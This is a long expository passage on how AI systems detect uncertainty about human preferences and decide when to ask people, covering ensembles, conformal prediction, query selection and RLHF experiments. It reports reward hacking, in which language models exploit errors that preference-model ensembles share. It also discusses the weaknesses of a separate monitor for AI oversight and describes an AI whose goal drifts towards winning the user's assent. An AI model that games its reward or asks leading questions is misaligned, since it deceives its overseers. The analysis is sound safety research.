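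Models trained in different ways may also score on different scales. To correct for this, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, subtract each model's typical score and divide by its typical spread, estimating both on data kept apart from training and testing. They warn that converting scores to ranks is not enough to make them comparable, since the gap between first and second place may be tiny for one model and huge for another. A single correction per model also doesn't remove every offset. If one model scores all poems higher than the others do, it will still disagree with them about every poem, even if they all rank the poems in the same order.

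### Disagreement that changes the action

A system only needs to ask when its hypotheses recommend different actions. If the cleaning robot finds a dirty sock, one hypothesis might give the laundry basket a score of 10 and another might give it 40. The variance is large, but if the basket is the best option under both, the user's answer would not change what the robot does.

Hypothesis A recommends discarding the child's drawing and hypothesis B recommends putting it on the table, so the disagreement matters, and regret measures how much. An action's regret under a hypothesis is the best available score under that hypothesis minus the action's own score. Discarding the drawing has a regret of 0 under A and 2 − (−50) = 52 under B. Putting it on the table has a regret of 7 under A and 0 under B. When two responses score nearly the same under each hypothesis, either choice has little regret,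 so the system can safely ignore a split vote between them.

Regret requires the hypotheses to share a common scale, because it compares 52 points under B with 7 under A. A vote on the best action doesn't require a common scale, since it uses only each hypothesis's own ranking. Both methods need a list of actions to compare. A language model has too many possible responses to list, so a practical system would compare only the ones it has sampled.

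### Choosing a cut-off

Lowering the cut-off catches more of the cases in which the system is wrong, but it also causes more false alarms, where the system asks even though it would have acted correctly. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods by researchers at ETH Zurich, separates missed cases, which are confident but wrong predictions, from false alarms, which are correct but unconfident ones. Each preference model gives every response a range of plausible rewards, and a prediction counts as confident if the ranges for the two responses being compared don't overlap.

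One of its examples has two systems that each make 110 predictions, 100 correct and 10 wrong. The first is confident in 40 of the correct predictions and 2 of the wrong ones. The second is confident in 70 of the correct predictions and 5 of the wrong ones. If each system asks a person whenever it is unconfident, the first asks 68 questions and misses 2 errors, while the second asks 35 questions and misses 5. If a missed error is c times as bad as a question, the total harm, measured in questions, is 68 + 2c for the first system and 35 + 5c for the second. The first system is better when a missed error is worse than 11 questions, and the second is better when it is less bad than that.

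The paper combines such counts into one ranking score. The version used in its experiments gives the first system about 0.33 and the second about 0.52, and another version gives both exactly 0.2. A high rank therefore doesn't mean that a method misses few errors, which is what a designer would care about most if errors had serious consequences.

The cut-off also depends on the ensemble, so a value copied from one ensemble to another could flag everything or nothing. Rubinstein and colleagues' version for detecting corrupted pictures had an average diversity score of 3.98 on ordinary pictures, 4.16 on mildly corrupted ones and 4.46 on badly corrupted ones. The first two averages are so close that a cut-off between them leaves little margin. Their version for unfamiliar categories averaged 1.54 on ordinary pictures and 4.06 on the wildlife photographs, so a cut-off is much easier to choose.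 Finding these averages still requires testing on unusual pictures, and the next novel situation may not resemble those pictures.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval so that it contains the true value at a stated rate. For a preference model that predicts human ratings, a simple version with a target rate of 90% works as follows.

1. The designer sets aside 99 rated responses that played no part in training. This is the calibration set.
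2. The model predicts each rating, and the designer records the size of each error.
3. The designer sorts the errors and takes the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For each new response, the interval runs from 0.8 below the predicted rating to 0.8 above it.

In general, with n calibration examples and an accepted miss rate α, the designer takes the error ranked (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. The guarantee is

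P[R ∈ I(X)] ≥ 1 − α

where X is a new response, R is its true rating and I(X) is the interval. The proof is short. Suppose the new response is exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that any order of the 100 would have been equally probable. Its error is then equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100, apart from ties, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. Nothing in this argument requires the model to be good, because a poor model just gets wide intervals.

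Conformal prediction assumes that the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, and a novel situation by definition violates this assumption. In the tank story, conformal prediction would have reported high confidence in the brightness classifier if it had been calibrated on the held-back photographs. Optimisation also violates the assumption, because a system that generates many responses and keeps the highest-scoring one selects for overestimates, and the calibration examples weren't selected that way.

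Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over all cases. If one case in ten is unusual, intervals that are always right on ordinary cases and always wrong on unusual ones still reach 90%. Conditional coverage, meaning 90% for each kind of case separately, would be much more useful. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that their conformal preference model approaches conditional coverage as data accumulate. Their proof assumes that the calibration and test cases come from the same distribution and that the model's estimates of the spread of ratings become accurate. They intend the intervals for a language model's responses during training, and acknowledge that severe changes in those responses may make the intervals unreliable.

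### Errors that every model shares

Agreement between models is strong evidence only if they make different mistakes. Suppose five models each choose between two answers and each is wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong in 0.1⁵ of cases, or 0.001%. If instead all five are wrong in the same 5% of cases and their remaining errors are independent, each model is still wrong in 10% of cases, but they now agree on the wrong answer in at least 5%.

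| | Independent errors | 5% of cases fool all five |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's error rate | 10% | 10% |
| All five right | 59.0% | 72.5% |
| The models disagree | 41.0% | 22.5% |
| All five wrong | 0.001% | 5.0% |
| Error rate when unanimous | 0.002% | 6.5% |

Checking for unanimity lowers the error rate of the ensemble with shared errors only from 10% to 6.5%, yet this ensemble would look better in use because it triggers about half as many questions as the independent one. Adding models doesn't help with the cases they all get wrong. If their errors are independent, adding models soon makes unanimity impractical, since fifty models would disagree in 99.5% of cases.

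Afrin and Shihab give a formula for how many independent models an ensemble is worth when it averages its scores:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

J is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In the example with shared errors, ρ is about 0.47, so the five models are equivalent to about 1.7 independent models. Adding more models at that correlation can't raise this figure above 1/ρ, or about 2.1. If all the errors have variance σ² and any offsets are the same for every model, the expected disagreement is σ² × (1 − ρ) × (J − 1)/J. This falls as the correlation rises, so the ensemble looks more certain as its members' errors become more alike.

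They also prove that no analysis of the models' scores alone can detect an error that all the models share. Suppose all five models give a flattering answer a score of 8. Its true quality may be 8, or it may be 3, with every model scoring it 5 points too high. The scores and the disagreement are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires outside information.

Designers often use one stronger AI judge as an outside check on an ensemble. Afrin and Shihab show that with only one judge, random noise in its scores cannot be distinguished from an error shared by the whole ensemble. Using two checks with independent errors avoids this problem, and they consider the method most credible when the checks work differently, such as an exact verifier and a separate AI judge.

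Searching for high-scoring responses makes shared errors more damaging. If a system picks the highest-scoring of K responses, the expected overestimate of the winner is at most

b + √(2v × ln K)

where b is the models' average offset for that prompt and v limits how far their averaged errors vary between responses. The bound assumes that very large errors are rare. Averaging over more models reduces v, but only down to the part that they share. Going from 16 responses to 256 multiplies the second term by √2.

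### Tests on language preference models

In an early test, Gleave and Irving checked whether an ensemble's variance could be used to find where a language preference model is wrong. They gave each copy of one pretrained language model a new random final layer and trained it on a different random half of the human comparisons between summaries. The ensemble's probabilities were accurate on average. When it gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 70% of the time. The researchers then repeatedly drew 16 unlabelled comparisons and revealed the human label for the one with the highest variance, until they had 4,096 labels. The resulting model was no more accurate than one trained on comparisons picked at random.

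To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with those of a preference model trained on all the data, so that they knew the correct probabilities. The rank correlation between an ensemble's variance and its actual error was 0.25 with three models and at most 0.36 with 42. Even the best ensemble's variance explained only about 13% of the variation in error. Gleave and Irving suspected that the models were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. They tested only summarisation, and their largest model had 1.3 billion parameters.

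Eisenstein and colleagues tested that suspicion the following year with the models they had pretrained from different random seeds. They compared ensembles of five models with different pretraining to ensembles of the same size whose members differed only in fine-tuning, the later training on preference data. In the summarisation task, they used a larger preference model to compare the response each ensemble picked with one from the original language model. Varying the pretraining helped only a little. With the biggest ensemble members, the picked response was rated better 90% of the time for different pretraining, 87.3% for different fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single model.

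When a language model was trained to maximise these rewards, the larger preference model's ratings sometimes fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. This happened least often when the ensemble's members had different pretraining. A separate AI judge, not trained on the preference data, detected more such cases than the larger preference model, which suggests that the larger model shared some of the ensembles' faults.

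The researchers also identified faults that all five members shared. In the human data for the dialogue task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the language model's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length in one task, and in another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and omitted numbers. In each case, the members had extended a pattern in the same way to responses unlike any in the data, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the fault.

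*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found a similar failure with newer models from four developers. The researchers trained a Qwen model to solve school mathematics problems and rewarded it with the average log probability that four models gave to its solution being correct. The four were the Qwen model itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, so the evaluators were not fully separate from the system they scored. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the average reward kept rising. The experiment tested only the average, so a system that stopped when the four disagreed might have done better.

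*RewardUQ* compares four ways to estimate uncertainty, using base models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters:

- 20 small output networks on top of one fixed language model
- eight sets of small trainable adjustments to a whole model
- one model with random parts switched off in each of 20 runs
- a Bayesian posterior over the weights of a single output layer

No method performed best in every test. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method, and the two methods that keep the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained on preferences. Increasing model size helped less and less, because larger models were also more often confident when wrong. All of these tests used fixed datasets, so they don't show how well the methods would work on a language model trained to exploit them.

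Pan and colleagues also tested their method on fixed datasets. For each method, they took the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measured how much of the variation in human ratings the method's predictions explained. On one dataset, the figure was 36% for a random half, 40% for a standard ensemble, 53% for the best of the other methods and 54% for their own. The methods also differ in how well they predict ratings, so these figures don't isolate the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Pan and colleagues say in the abstract that their method reduces reward hacking, in which a language model scores well by exploiting errors in the reward. But they don't train a language model in the reported experiments, and they leave broader tests of this to future work.

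### When the annotators disagree

A system can also mistake disagreement among people for its own lack of knowledge. Suppose four models each give response b a 50% chance of being preferred. Another four give it 90%, 90%, 10% and 10%. Both sets average 50%, but the first four agree that people are evenly split, while the second four make conflicting claims that more labels could settle. Statisticians call the randomness in people's choices aleatoric uncertainty and the model's own ignorance epistemic uncertainty. The total variance of the choice is the sum of the two:

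total = variance of the models' probabilities + average of pₘ × (1 − pₘ)

where pₘ is model m's probability for b. For the first set this is 0 + 0.25, and for the second it is 0.16 + 0.09. A system that looks only at the average, or at the total, can't distinguish them. Gleave and Irving suggest this as a reason why choosing the comparisons with probabilities closest to 50% also failed to beat random selection.

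Counting votes can make the confusion worse. If people are evenly split, five good models might each put the probability of b between 49% and 51%. Small random differences in training would then decide each model's vote, and a 3–2 result would count as the greatest possible disagreement between five models. The system would ask a person and learn that person's taste, but the next person might give the opposite answer.

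Annotators often disagree about which of two responses is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Even after excluding pairs with only ties or slight preferences, the paper found disagreement in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. It then sorted a sample of these disagreements by cause, with some pairs having more than one. The length and detail of the responses played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and an ambiguous prompt in 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses, which some annotators might have missed, played a part in only 14% and 24%.

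Standard training obscures these splits. Zhang and colleagues trained a preference model on the majority choice for each MultiPref pair and measured the average probability it gave to the response it favoured. The average was 0.786 when annotators largely agreed and 0.798 when they were divided. Training on every individual label lowered these figures to 0.669 and 0.663, but the model still did not separate the two kinds of pair. An ensemble trained on majority choices could therefore agree on a question that divides people, and a system that relied on it would follow the majority without asking.

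A model can separate the two kinds of uncertainty by predicting a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number. According to *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for language models, the variance of that distribution reflects ambiguity in the human data, whereas a posterior over the model's weights captures the model's own uncertainty. Some training methods subtract the first kind of variance from the reward. This discourages responses that people disagree about, but such disagreement may have little to do with whether the model is in a novel situation.

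Zhang and colleagues trained models of this type on all the individual labels and report that the models identified divided pairs better than standard preference models did, with an AUROC 0.16 higher. The models learn the predicted range from past annotators, so it can also be wrong for new cases. A system would need to compare several such models to find out whether they all predict that people are divided.

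## How a system chooses what to ask

A person's answer is informative only if the plausible hypotheses predict different answers, and even then it may not change what the system does. Some methods choose queries by estimating how far an answer would shrink the set of plausible hypotheses, and others by estimating how much it would improve the next action. In KWIK learning, the system takes cases as they arrive and asks whenever the hypotheses disagree about the current one.

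### Dividing the plausible set

In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) proposed asking about the case that splits the hypotheses most evenly. Their method repeats four steps.

1. Draw an even number of models at random from the hypotheses that fit all the labelled examples. These models are the committee.
2. Go through unlabelled cases until one divides the committee in half.
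3. Ask for the correct label of that case.
4. Add the label to the data and draw a new committee.

The target is an even split because it makes the answer as informative as possible. If the plausible set has size V, and hypotheses making up V⁺ of it predict "yes" and V⁻ predict "no", the expected information gain in bits is

I = −(V⁺/V) × log₂(V⁺/V) − (V⁻/V) × log₂(V⁻/V)

A yes-or-no question is expected to provide 1 bit of information if it splits the hypotheses evenly and 0.469 bits if it splits them 90% to 10%. These values assume that the hypotheses are equally likely and that the answer is always right.

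The choice of question matters a great deal in a game where a player guesses a hidden number between 0 and 1 and learns after each guess whether the number is higher or lower. Ten random guesses leave an interval one sixth the size of the original on average, while ten guesses at the midpoint of the remaining interval leave 1/1,024 of it. Seung and colleagues found the same pattern for the perceptron, a very simple neural network, whose error fell in inverse proportion to the number of random examples but exponentially with the number of committee queries. *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) proved that a committee of two is enough for an exponential fall, provided the information gain per query stays above some positive minimum.

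In the perceptron simulations, examples chosen by a committee of two were hardly better than random ones early on. Later, the learner has trouble finding anything to ask. If two hypotheses disagree about one case in 10,000, the program has to go through about 10,000 cases to find a disagreement, and a tank in sunshine may be that rare.

People's choices are also partly random, so a system that learns from them needs a more general formula:

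I(q) = H(average prediction) − average of H(each hypothesis's prediction)

The information gain from a question is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions, measured in bits. If four equally likely preference models all give response b a 50% chance of being preferred, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. If the models give 90%, 90%, 10% and 10%, the gain is 1 − 0.469, or 0.531 bits. Some systems choose queries using only the second term, the average entropy of the individual predictions. They would pick the first pair of responses, even though the answer would not help distinguish between the models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) criticises the measure for this reason.

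### What an answer is worth

The cleaning robot assigns probability 0.9 to hypothesis A, under which it should discard the child's drawing, and 0.1 to B, under which it should keep it. Its uncertainty is 0.469 bits, but that figure would be the same for a shopping list. The expected value of information (EVOI) takes the consequences into account:

EVOI(q) = Σₐ P(a | q) × maxₓ E[r(x) | a] − maxₓ E[r(x)]

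Here a is a possible answer, x is an action, and E[r(x)] is the action's expected reward. The first term is the expected reward if the robot asks and then takes the best action given the answer. The second is the expected reward if it acts now.

If the robot acts now, it will discard the drawing, for an expected value of 4 points. If it asks first, it will learn with probability 0.9 that A is right and discard the drawing for 10 points, and with probability 0.1 that B is right and put the drawing on the table for 2 points. The expected value of asking, before subtracting any penalty for interrupting the user, is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 points, which is 5.2 more than acting now. Asking is therefore better if the penalty is less than 5.2 points.

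Suppose the robot could ask about two other things. It doesn't know which of two drawers the pens belong in. Both are equally likely, and the right drawer scores 1 point while the wrong one scores 0. It also doesn't know whether putting a sock in the laundry basket is worth 10 points or 40, but the basket is the best place either way.

| Question | Information gain (bits) | EVOI (points) |
|---|---|---|
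| Should the drawing be kept? | 0.469 | 5.2 |
| Which drawer is for pens? | 1 | 0.5 |
| How much does the sock matter? | 1 | 0 |

A robot that maximised information gain would ask about the pens or the sock first.

As long as the robot's best guess is to discard the drawing, the value of asking about it equals the probability of B times 52, the regret of discarding it if B is true. At a probability of 0.01, asking is worth 0.52 points. If the robot has never considered B, it calculates that asking is worth nothing. The overconfidence that would lead it to destroy the drawing therefore also stops it from asking.

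Judging questions one at a time can fail too. Suppose a sheet of paper is safe to discard only if it is a practice copy and the child has finished with it. Each condition holds with probability 0.5, independently of the other. Discarding the sheet scores 10 if both hold and −50 otherwise, while putting it on the table always scores 3. If the robot asks about one condition and the answer is "yes", discarding still has an expected value of −20, so the robot would choose the table anyway. Either question alone is worth nothing, but asking both raises the expected value from 3 to 4.75. A robot that looks only one question ahead would therefore ask neither.

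The formula also takes a lot of computation. For every question and every possible answer, the system has to update its posterior and find the best action again. If finding the best action means training an agent by reinforcement learning, each possible answer needs its own training run.

### Knows what it knows

A system that follows EVOI will sometimes act even though its hypotheses disagree, because the answer isn't worth the trouble of asking. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a stricter standard, called KWIK. At each step, the environment presents a case, possibly the worst one for the learner. The learner must either answer within a small margin ε of the truth or output ⊥, meaning "I don't know", after which it sees the correct answer, possibly with noise. A single answer outside the margin counts as failure. The probability of failure must be at most δ, and the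 number of ⊥s must stay within a fixed limit.

For a finite set of hypotheses and labels without noise, the procedure is simple.

1. Start with every hypothesis in the plausible set.
2. When a case arrives, collect the answers that the remaining hypotheses give.
3. If they all give the same answer, return it.
4. Otherwise output ⊥, ask for the label, and delete every hypothesis that got it wrong.

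Given a set H of hypotheses, the learner asks at most |H| − 1 questions. It asks only when at least two remaining hypotheses give different answers. They can't both be right, so each label lets the learner delete at least one. The correct hypothesis is in H by assumption and always matches the label, so the learner never deletes it. After |H| − 1 deletions, only the correct hypothesis is left and the learner stops asking. The learner also never gives a wrong answer, because it answers only when all remaining hypotheses agree, and the correct one is among them.

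Li and colleagues describe a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a particular peacemaker is there too. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so a learner needs at most 89 questions to predict fights without error. Memorising the outcome for every possible group could take 1,024 questions.

A learner that picks its own questions can need far fewer than the limit of |H| − 1. Suppose there are 1,024 hypotheses, each with a different cut-off on a brightness scale, and each labels pictures darker than its cut-off "tank". If the correct cut-off is the darkest and pictures arrive from brightest to darkest, each label may delete just one hypothesis, so the learner asks 1,023 questions. A learner that can choose the pictures starts in the middle of the scale and deletes half the hypotheses each time, so it needs only ten questions,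 because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Ten are enough only when every remaining set of hypotheses has a question that halves it. If each hypothesis labelled one picture of its own "tank" and all the others "no tank", no question would halve the original set.

A learner that refuses to guess may need many questions, even to learn a simple rule. Suppose the answer is "yes" only if certain of n yes-or-no conditions all hold. A learner that is allowed to guess can find the right conditions with at most n + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner, which cannot guess, may need a number of questions that grows like 2^(n/2). For 40 conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million questions.

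Noise in people's answers further increases the number of questions needed. To estimate the probability that people prefer one response to another, Li and colleagues' method needs (1/(2ε²)) × ln(2/δ) independent answers about that pair. Estimating it within 10 percentage points (ε = 0.1) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) takes 185 answers. For a reward that is a weighted sum of d features, d questions are enough without noise, but with noise the bound on the number of questions grows roughly as d³/ε⁴.

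Taylor and colleagues were interested in KWIK because it doesn't require new cases to resemble old ones. The limit on the number of questions would still hold even if an enemy learned about a tank classifier and started disguising tanks. But they note that efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and weighted sums of a few features. The guarantee against wrong answers also depends on realizability. "Agnostic" versions relax this assumption but need many more questions.

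### The edge of a concept or the choice between concepts

The ten questions in the brightness example find the cut-off efficiently, but none of them is about tanks. Suppose the designer adds one more hypothesis, "the picture contains a tank", and treats all 1,025 as equally likely. Asking about a picture of a tank in bright sunshine would divide the hypotheses 1,024 to 1 and provide about 0.01 bits of information, while asking about a plain grey rectangle of medium brightness would divide them 512 to 513 and provide almost a full bit.

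The learner shows the user a grey rectangle, the user labels it "no tank" without knowing why it was shown, and the learner moves on to a darker one. It shows the sunny tank only after nine or ten rectangles. If the tank hypothesis is missing from the set, the learner never shows the sunny tank and ends up with a precise cut-off for the wrong concept.

Locating the edge of a concept assumes that the learner already has the right concept. In the tank story, the system needs to ask the user which of two concepts the photographs were meant to teach. A designer could encourage that question by giving half the probability to the tank hypothesis and dividing the other half among the brightness cut-offs. Asking about the sunny tank first would then provide a full bit of information. This requires knowing which hypotheses are versions of the same concept. Methods such as DivDis and ACE, which train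 a few heads to rely on different features, try to group hypotheses this way without anyone naming the features.

Soares worries that a system would ask about wind and elevation long before brains, which is the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose the value of an outcome could depend on fifty irrelevant quantities, each with 1,024 equally likely settings. Each quantity then adds ten bits of uncertainty. A yes-or-no question provides at most one bit, so settling them all would take at least 500 questions. A system that chooses questions by information gain has no reason to leave these until last.

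EVOI could put the questions in a better order. If brains matter, filling the world with cheerful dolls has enormous regret, so asking whether brains matter is valuable even if the probability is small. Questions about elevation would be less valuable because the answers would rarely change the best plan by much. But the calculation needs a hypothesis in which brains matter and a rough estimate of the stakes. Soares suggests that a system with a detailed model of people might already have the data to work out that they care more about brains than about breezes. He leaves open how to make the system use that knowledge correctly.

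### Choosing comparisons in practice

Most practical systems use ensemble disagreement in place of either formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by showing people pairs of one- to two-second clips and asking which clip was better. Three preference models, each trained on a different random resampling of the answers, predicted the choice for ten times as many pairs as people would see. The program then sent people the pairs on which the three models' predictions had the highest variance.

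To test whether choosing pairs by disagreement helped, the researchers repeated the training with randomly chosen pairs. They used simulated answers based on each task's true reward, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. In some tasks, choosing by disagreement made the results worse. The experiment didn't establish why, but clips that three models rate differently may be odd ones that have little to do with playing well. The researchers call the method a crude approximation and say that the ideal criterion would be the expected value of information.

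The timing of the questions also mattered. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agents performed poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless rallies. As an agent improves, it reaches situations that its early behaviour never produced, and comparisons of that early behaviour don't determine what the reward should be in the new situations.

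Later tests against random selection have also had mixed results. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), six people each labelled 100 comparisons of routes through a maze. When 15 comparisons were chosen from one person's labels, random selection worked slightly better than ensemble disagreement. Disagreement was slightly better when all 600 labels were available, and consistently better on the much larger original dataset. The paper's explanation is that the selection method matters more when the pool of comparisons is larger.

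*LEMUR* (2026), which studies learning from several teachers with conflicting preferences, reports a similar result for control tasks. Choosing pairs at random achieved most of the possible performance, and picking the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed added a modest gain. The amount of behaviour shown in each query mattered much more. Christiano and colleagues had also found that the system learned more per comparison from longer clips, though less per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip.

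For language models, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a system that generates its own comparisons as it trains. It processes prompts in batches of 64.

1. The language model writes 16 responses to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs.
2. For every pair, 100 versions of the preference model predict the probability that a person would prefer one response to the other.
3. The program picks the pair for which these 100 probabilities have the highest variance.
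4. A simulator of human feedback chooses the better response.
5. The program uses the 64 choices to update its main reward estimate and then each of the 100 versions.

Variance in the predicted probability is zero when all 100 versions predict an even split, so this rule doesn't favour pairs merely because they are predicted to divide people. Gleave and Irving used the same kind of measure and did no better than with random comparisons, but they chose from a fixed collection and their ensemble members were probably too alike. In the newer system, the questions change with the language model's current behaviour. Each version also contains a fixed random network, much like the ones that keep HyRe's heads different. Since the feedback is simulated, the setup can't test whether people would find the chosen pairs harder to judge than ordinary ones.

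The rule still doesn't account for what the answer would change, so the most disputed pair could be two poor responses that the system would never give. EVOI would avoid this, and it takes less computation here than for a robot because the system could limit its choice to the 16 responses it has already written. For each pair, the system would reweight the 100 versions under each of the two possible answers and check whether a different response scored highest. But that calculation covers only one prompt, so it would leave out most of the benefit of an answer that improved the system's responses to thousands of other prompts.

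### Asking about behaviour that has not happened

A system that can ask only about recorded behaviour may have no example that distinguishes between its hypotheses. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that invents such examples, and uses the trolley problem as an illustration. One reward function counts only how many people the train harms, and another forbids diverting it towards anyone. Both recommend the same action if the other track is empty or if the current track has fewer people. They differ when the other track has people on it but fewer than the current track, which almost never happens on ordinary train journeys.

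The method, ReQueST, first trains a generative model of how the environment behaves, and then searches for an imagined sequence of events τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ × log p(τ)

Here p(τ) is how probable the generative model considers the sequence, J(τ) is how useful it would be to ask about, and λ sets how strongly the search favours realistic sequences. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. ReQueST produces separate queries for four versions of J:

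- **Uncertainty.** The ensemble's predictions differ as much as possible. The score is the average KL divergence of each member's prediction from the ensemble's mean, which is the general information-gain formula written another way.
- **High reward.** The ensemble predicts the best possible outcome, so the user can see whether it really is good.
- **Low reward.** The ensemble predicts something terrible, which adds examples of unsafe behaviour to the data.
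- **Novelty.** The sequence is as different as possible from those the user has already labelled.

High-reward queries don't depend on disagreement within the ensemble, so they can expose a mistake that every member shares. If five preference models all overrate lists, a search for the highest-scoring response will probably produce a list, and the user can object to it.

In one test, an agent trained near its goal in one corner of a map and was later placed in the opposite corner, close to a trap. The researchers had deliberately made the trap almost impossible to encounter in training. Baseline methods that asked only about behaviour in the training environment never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position from imagined visits, and its agent never entered the trap. Simulated users with perfect knowledge of the reward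 answered all the questions.

Most of the advantage in the simpler tests may come from asking about situations outside the training environment. ReQueST learned faster than random sampling from the same generative model on the map and in a test with handwritten digits, but its clearest advantage was in a car-racing game. The best value of λ also varied between tests. Unrealistic queries were essential on the map, where the agent had to learn about places it had never been. In the racing game, ReQueST did best when restricted to sequences that were plausible under the generative model. The researchers note that strange images can be hard for a user to interpret and label.

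The generative model also has to be able to produce the cases the system needs to ask about. In the digit test, the labelled examples covered only 5 to 9 and the later test covered 0 to 4, but the generative model had been trained on pictures of all ten digits. A model whose training data included nothing like an animatronic doll might not produce one to ask about.

### Asking in words

A language model can ask about the distinction directly, for example "Do you want to keep this drawing?", so nobody has to infer the point of a grey rectangle. But it has to notice that a request is ambiguous and then ask instead of guessing. In one exchange, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, was asked for a three-day trip plan for Hawaii. It noted in its reasoning that the user hadn't named an island, but leaned towards Oahu because it is a common choice. When the prompt also told it to stop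 and ask about anything unclear, its reasoning began with the need to find out which island the user wanted. This is only an anecdote about an older model, but it shows that recognising an ambiguity doesn't always lead to a question.

Guessing can be reasonable. Suppose Oahu is right with probability 0.5, a plan for the right island is worth 10 points, and a plan for the wrong one is worth 2 because the user can quickly ask for another. Guessing has an expected value of 6, so a question that reveals the right island is worth 4 points. If the model is an agent that books non-refundable flights before reporting back, a wrong guess might score −50, which lowers the expected value of guessing to −20. If the agent could also do nothing and score 0, doing nothing would be its best action without an answer, and the question would be worth 10 points. For an agent that never considers doing nothing,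 the same question would be worth 30.

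## Why asking people can fail

The calculations in favour of asking assume that the person understands the question, knows the answer and gives it in time. They also assume that asking only reveals what the person wants and doesn't change it. These assumptions are reasonable when a system asks about photographs of tanks, but they are less likely to hold as systems become more capable than the people they ask.

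### Cases that nobody can display

An image classifier can at least show its user a picture, such as the tank in sunshine, but the user may still not understand the question. In *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page on Arbital, a site that explained alignment ideas, the user who labels the grey rectangles has no idea what is going on. A person learning from the same photographs might ask which of the possible categories the user meant.

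A more capable system may be unable to show people what it is asking about. Suppose an AI that runs a chemical plant has learned to treat some pattern across 10,000 sensor readings as a single thing, and its two hypotheses differ on whether people want more of it. The pattern has no name and can't be photographed. The AI could print all 10,000 readings, but the operators would learn nothing about the pattern from them.

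An AI that uses language well might avoid this problem by describing the pattern's effects, for example by saying that one setting wears out the pumps and the other warms the river. Whether the operators can rely on that description depends on why the AI gives it.

### A simple monitor or a system that wants to ask

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, considers two ways to make an AI ask people and finds a serious fault in each. He last revised his argument in January 2026.

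In the first design, a separate monitor checks the AI for signs that its learned concepts are breaking down. When it detects one, it halts the AI and prints the state of the network. Engineers then work out what the AI was evaluating and enter a score by hand. This protects against mistakes in the AI's goals, because the monitor doesn't depend on those goals.

Byrnes is cautiously optimistic about the detection step, but he doubts that engineers would have the speed, staff or interpretability tools (methods for reading a network's internal state) to keep up with the alarms. People can explain unfamiliar ideas to each other only by modelling what the listener is thinking and choosing words to suit, which a simple program can't do.

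In the second design, the AI itself wants to seek clarification, so it can use all its abilities to do this well. It could learn which cases are doubtful and how and when its user prefers to answer questions. But "seek clarification from my supervisor" is also a learned goal, and like any other, it may fail in new cases. Byrnes asks what the AI would do if its supervisor were drunk, dead or confused, or if the AI asked a leading question. The AI would have to work out what seeking clarification means in these cases, and no independent check would catch its mistakes.

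Comments on the Arbital page anticipate this problem. One suggests building systems that respect people's preferences about when to ask. A moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say about an odd picture, so the difficulty seems to be motivation rather than ability. The reply is that a system may be using induction to learn what a "user" is or "wants", so it can't assume that problem is solved. Another comment agrees and adds that easier inferences could guide harder ones if designers worked out how far to trust the lowest level.

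Designers could combine the two approaches by having a simple monitor decide when to ask and the AI write the question. The monitor would guarantee that a question reaches a person, but the question might still be unclear or unfair, because the system writing it is the one whose goals are in doubt.

### Whether a wish to be helpful corrects itself

Paul Christiano, who led the Atari experiments with human comparisons, has argued that an AI's idea of helpfulness doesn't have to be exactly right at the start. His argument concerns corrigible agents, which accept and assist correction by the people in charge of them. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* quotes the central step, that such an agent prefers to build other agents that share its overseer's preferences, even if it doesn't yet share them perfectly itself. An agent that knows only roughly what its overseer wants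 still knows that the overseer would like it to get things right, so it has a reason to look for its own errors and help fix them. Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction", by analogy with a wide bowl in which a ball rolls to the bottom from almost any starting point.

The argument works well for some mistakes. If the cleaning robot wrongly believes that toys belong in the blue box, the user complains and the robot changes its belief. But the robot's idea of what the user wants might instead drift towards "whatever the user says yes to". It asks, "Shall I clear the floor?" The user, who hasn't seen the drawing, says yes, and the robot throws the drawing in the bin. When the robot reviews what it did, it finds that it asked and the user agreed, so it sees nothing to correct.

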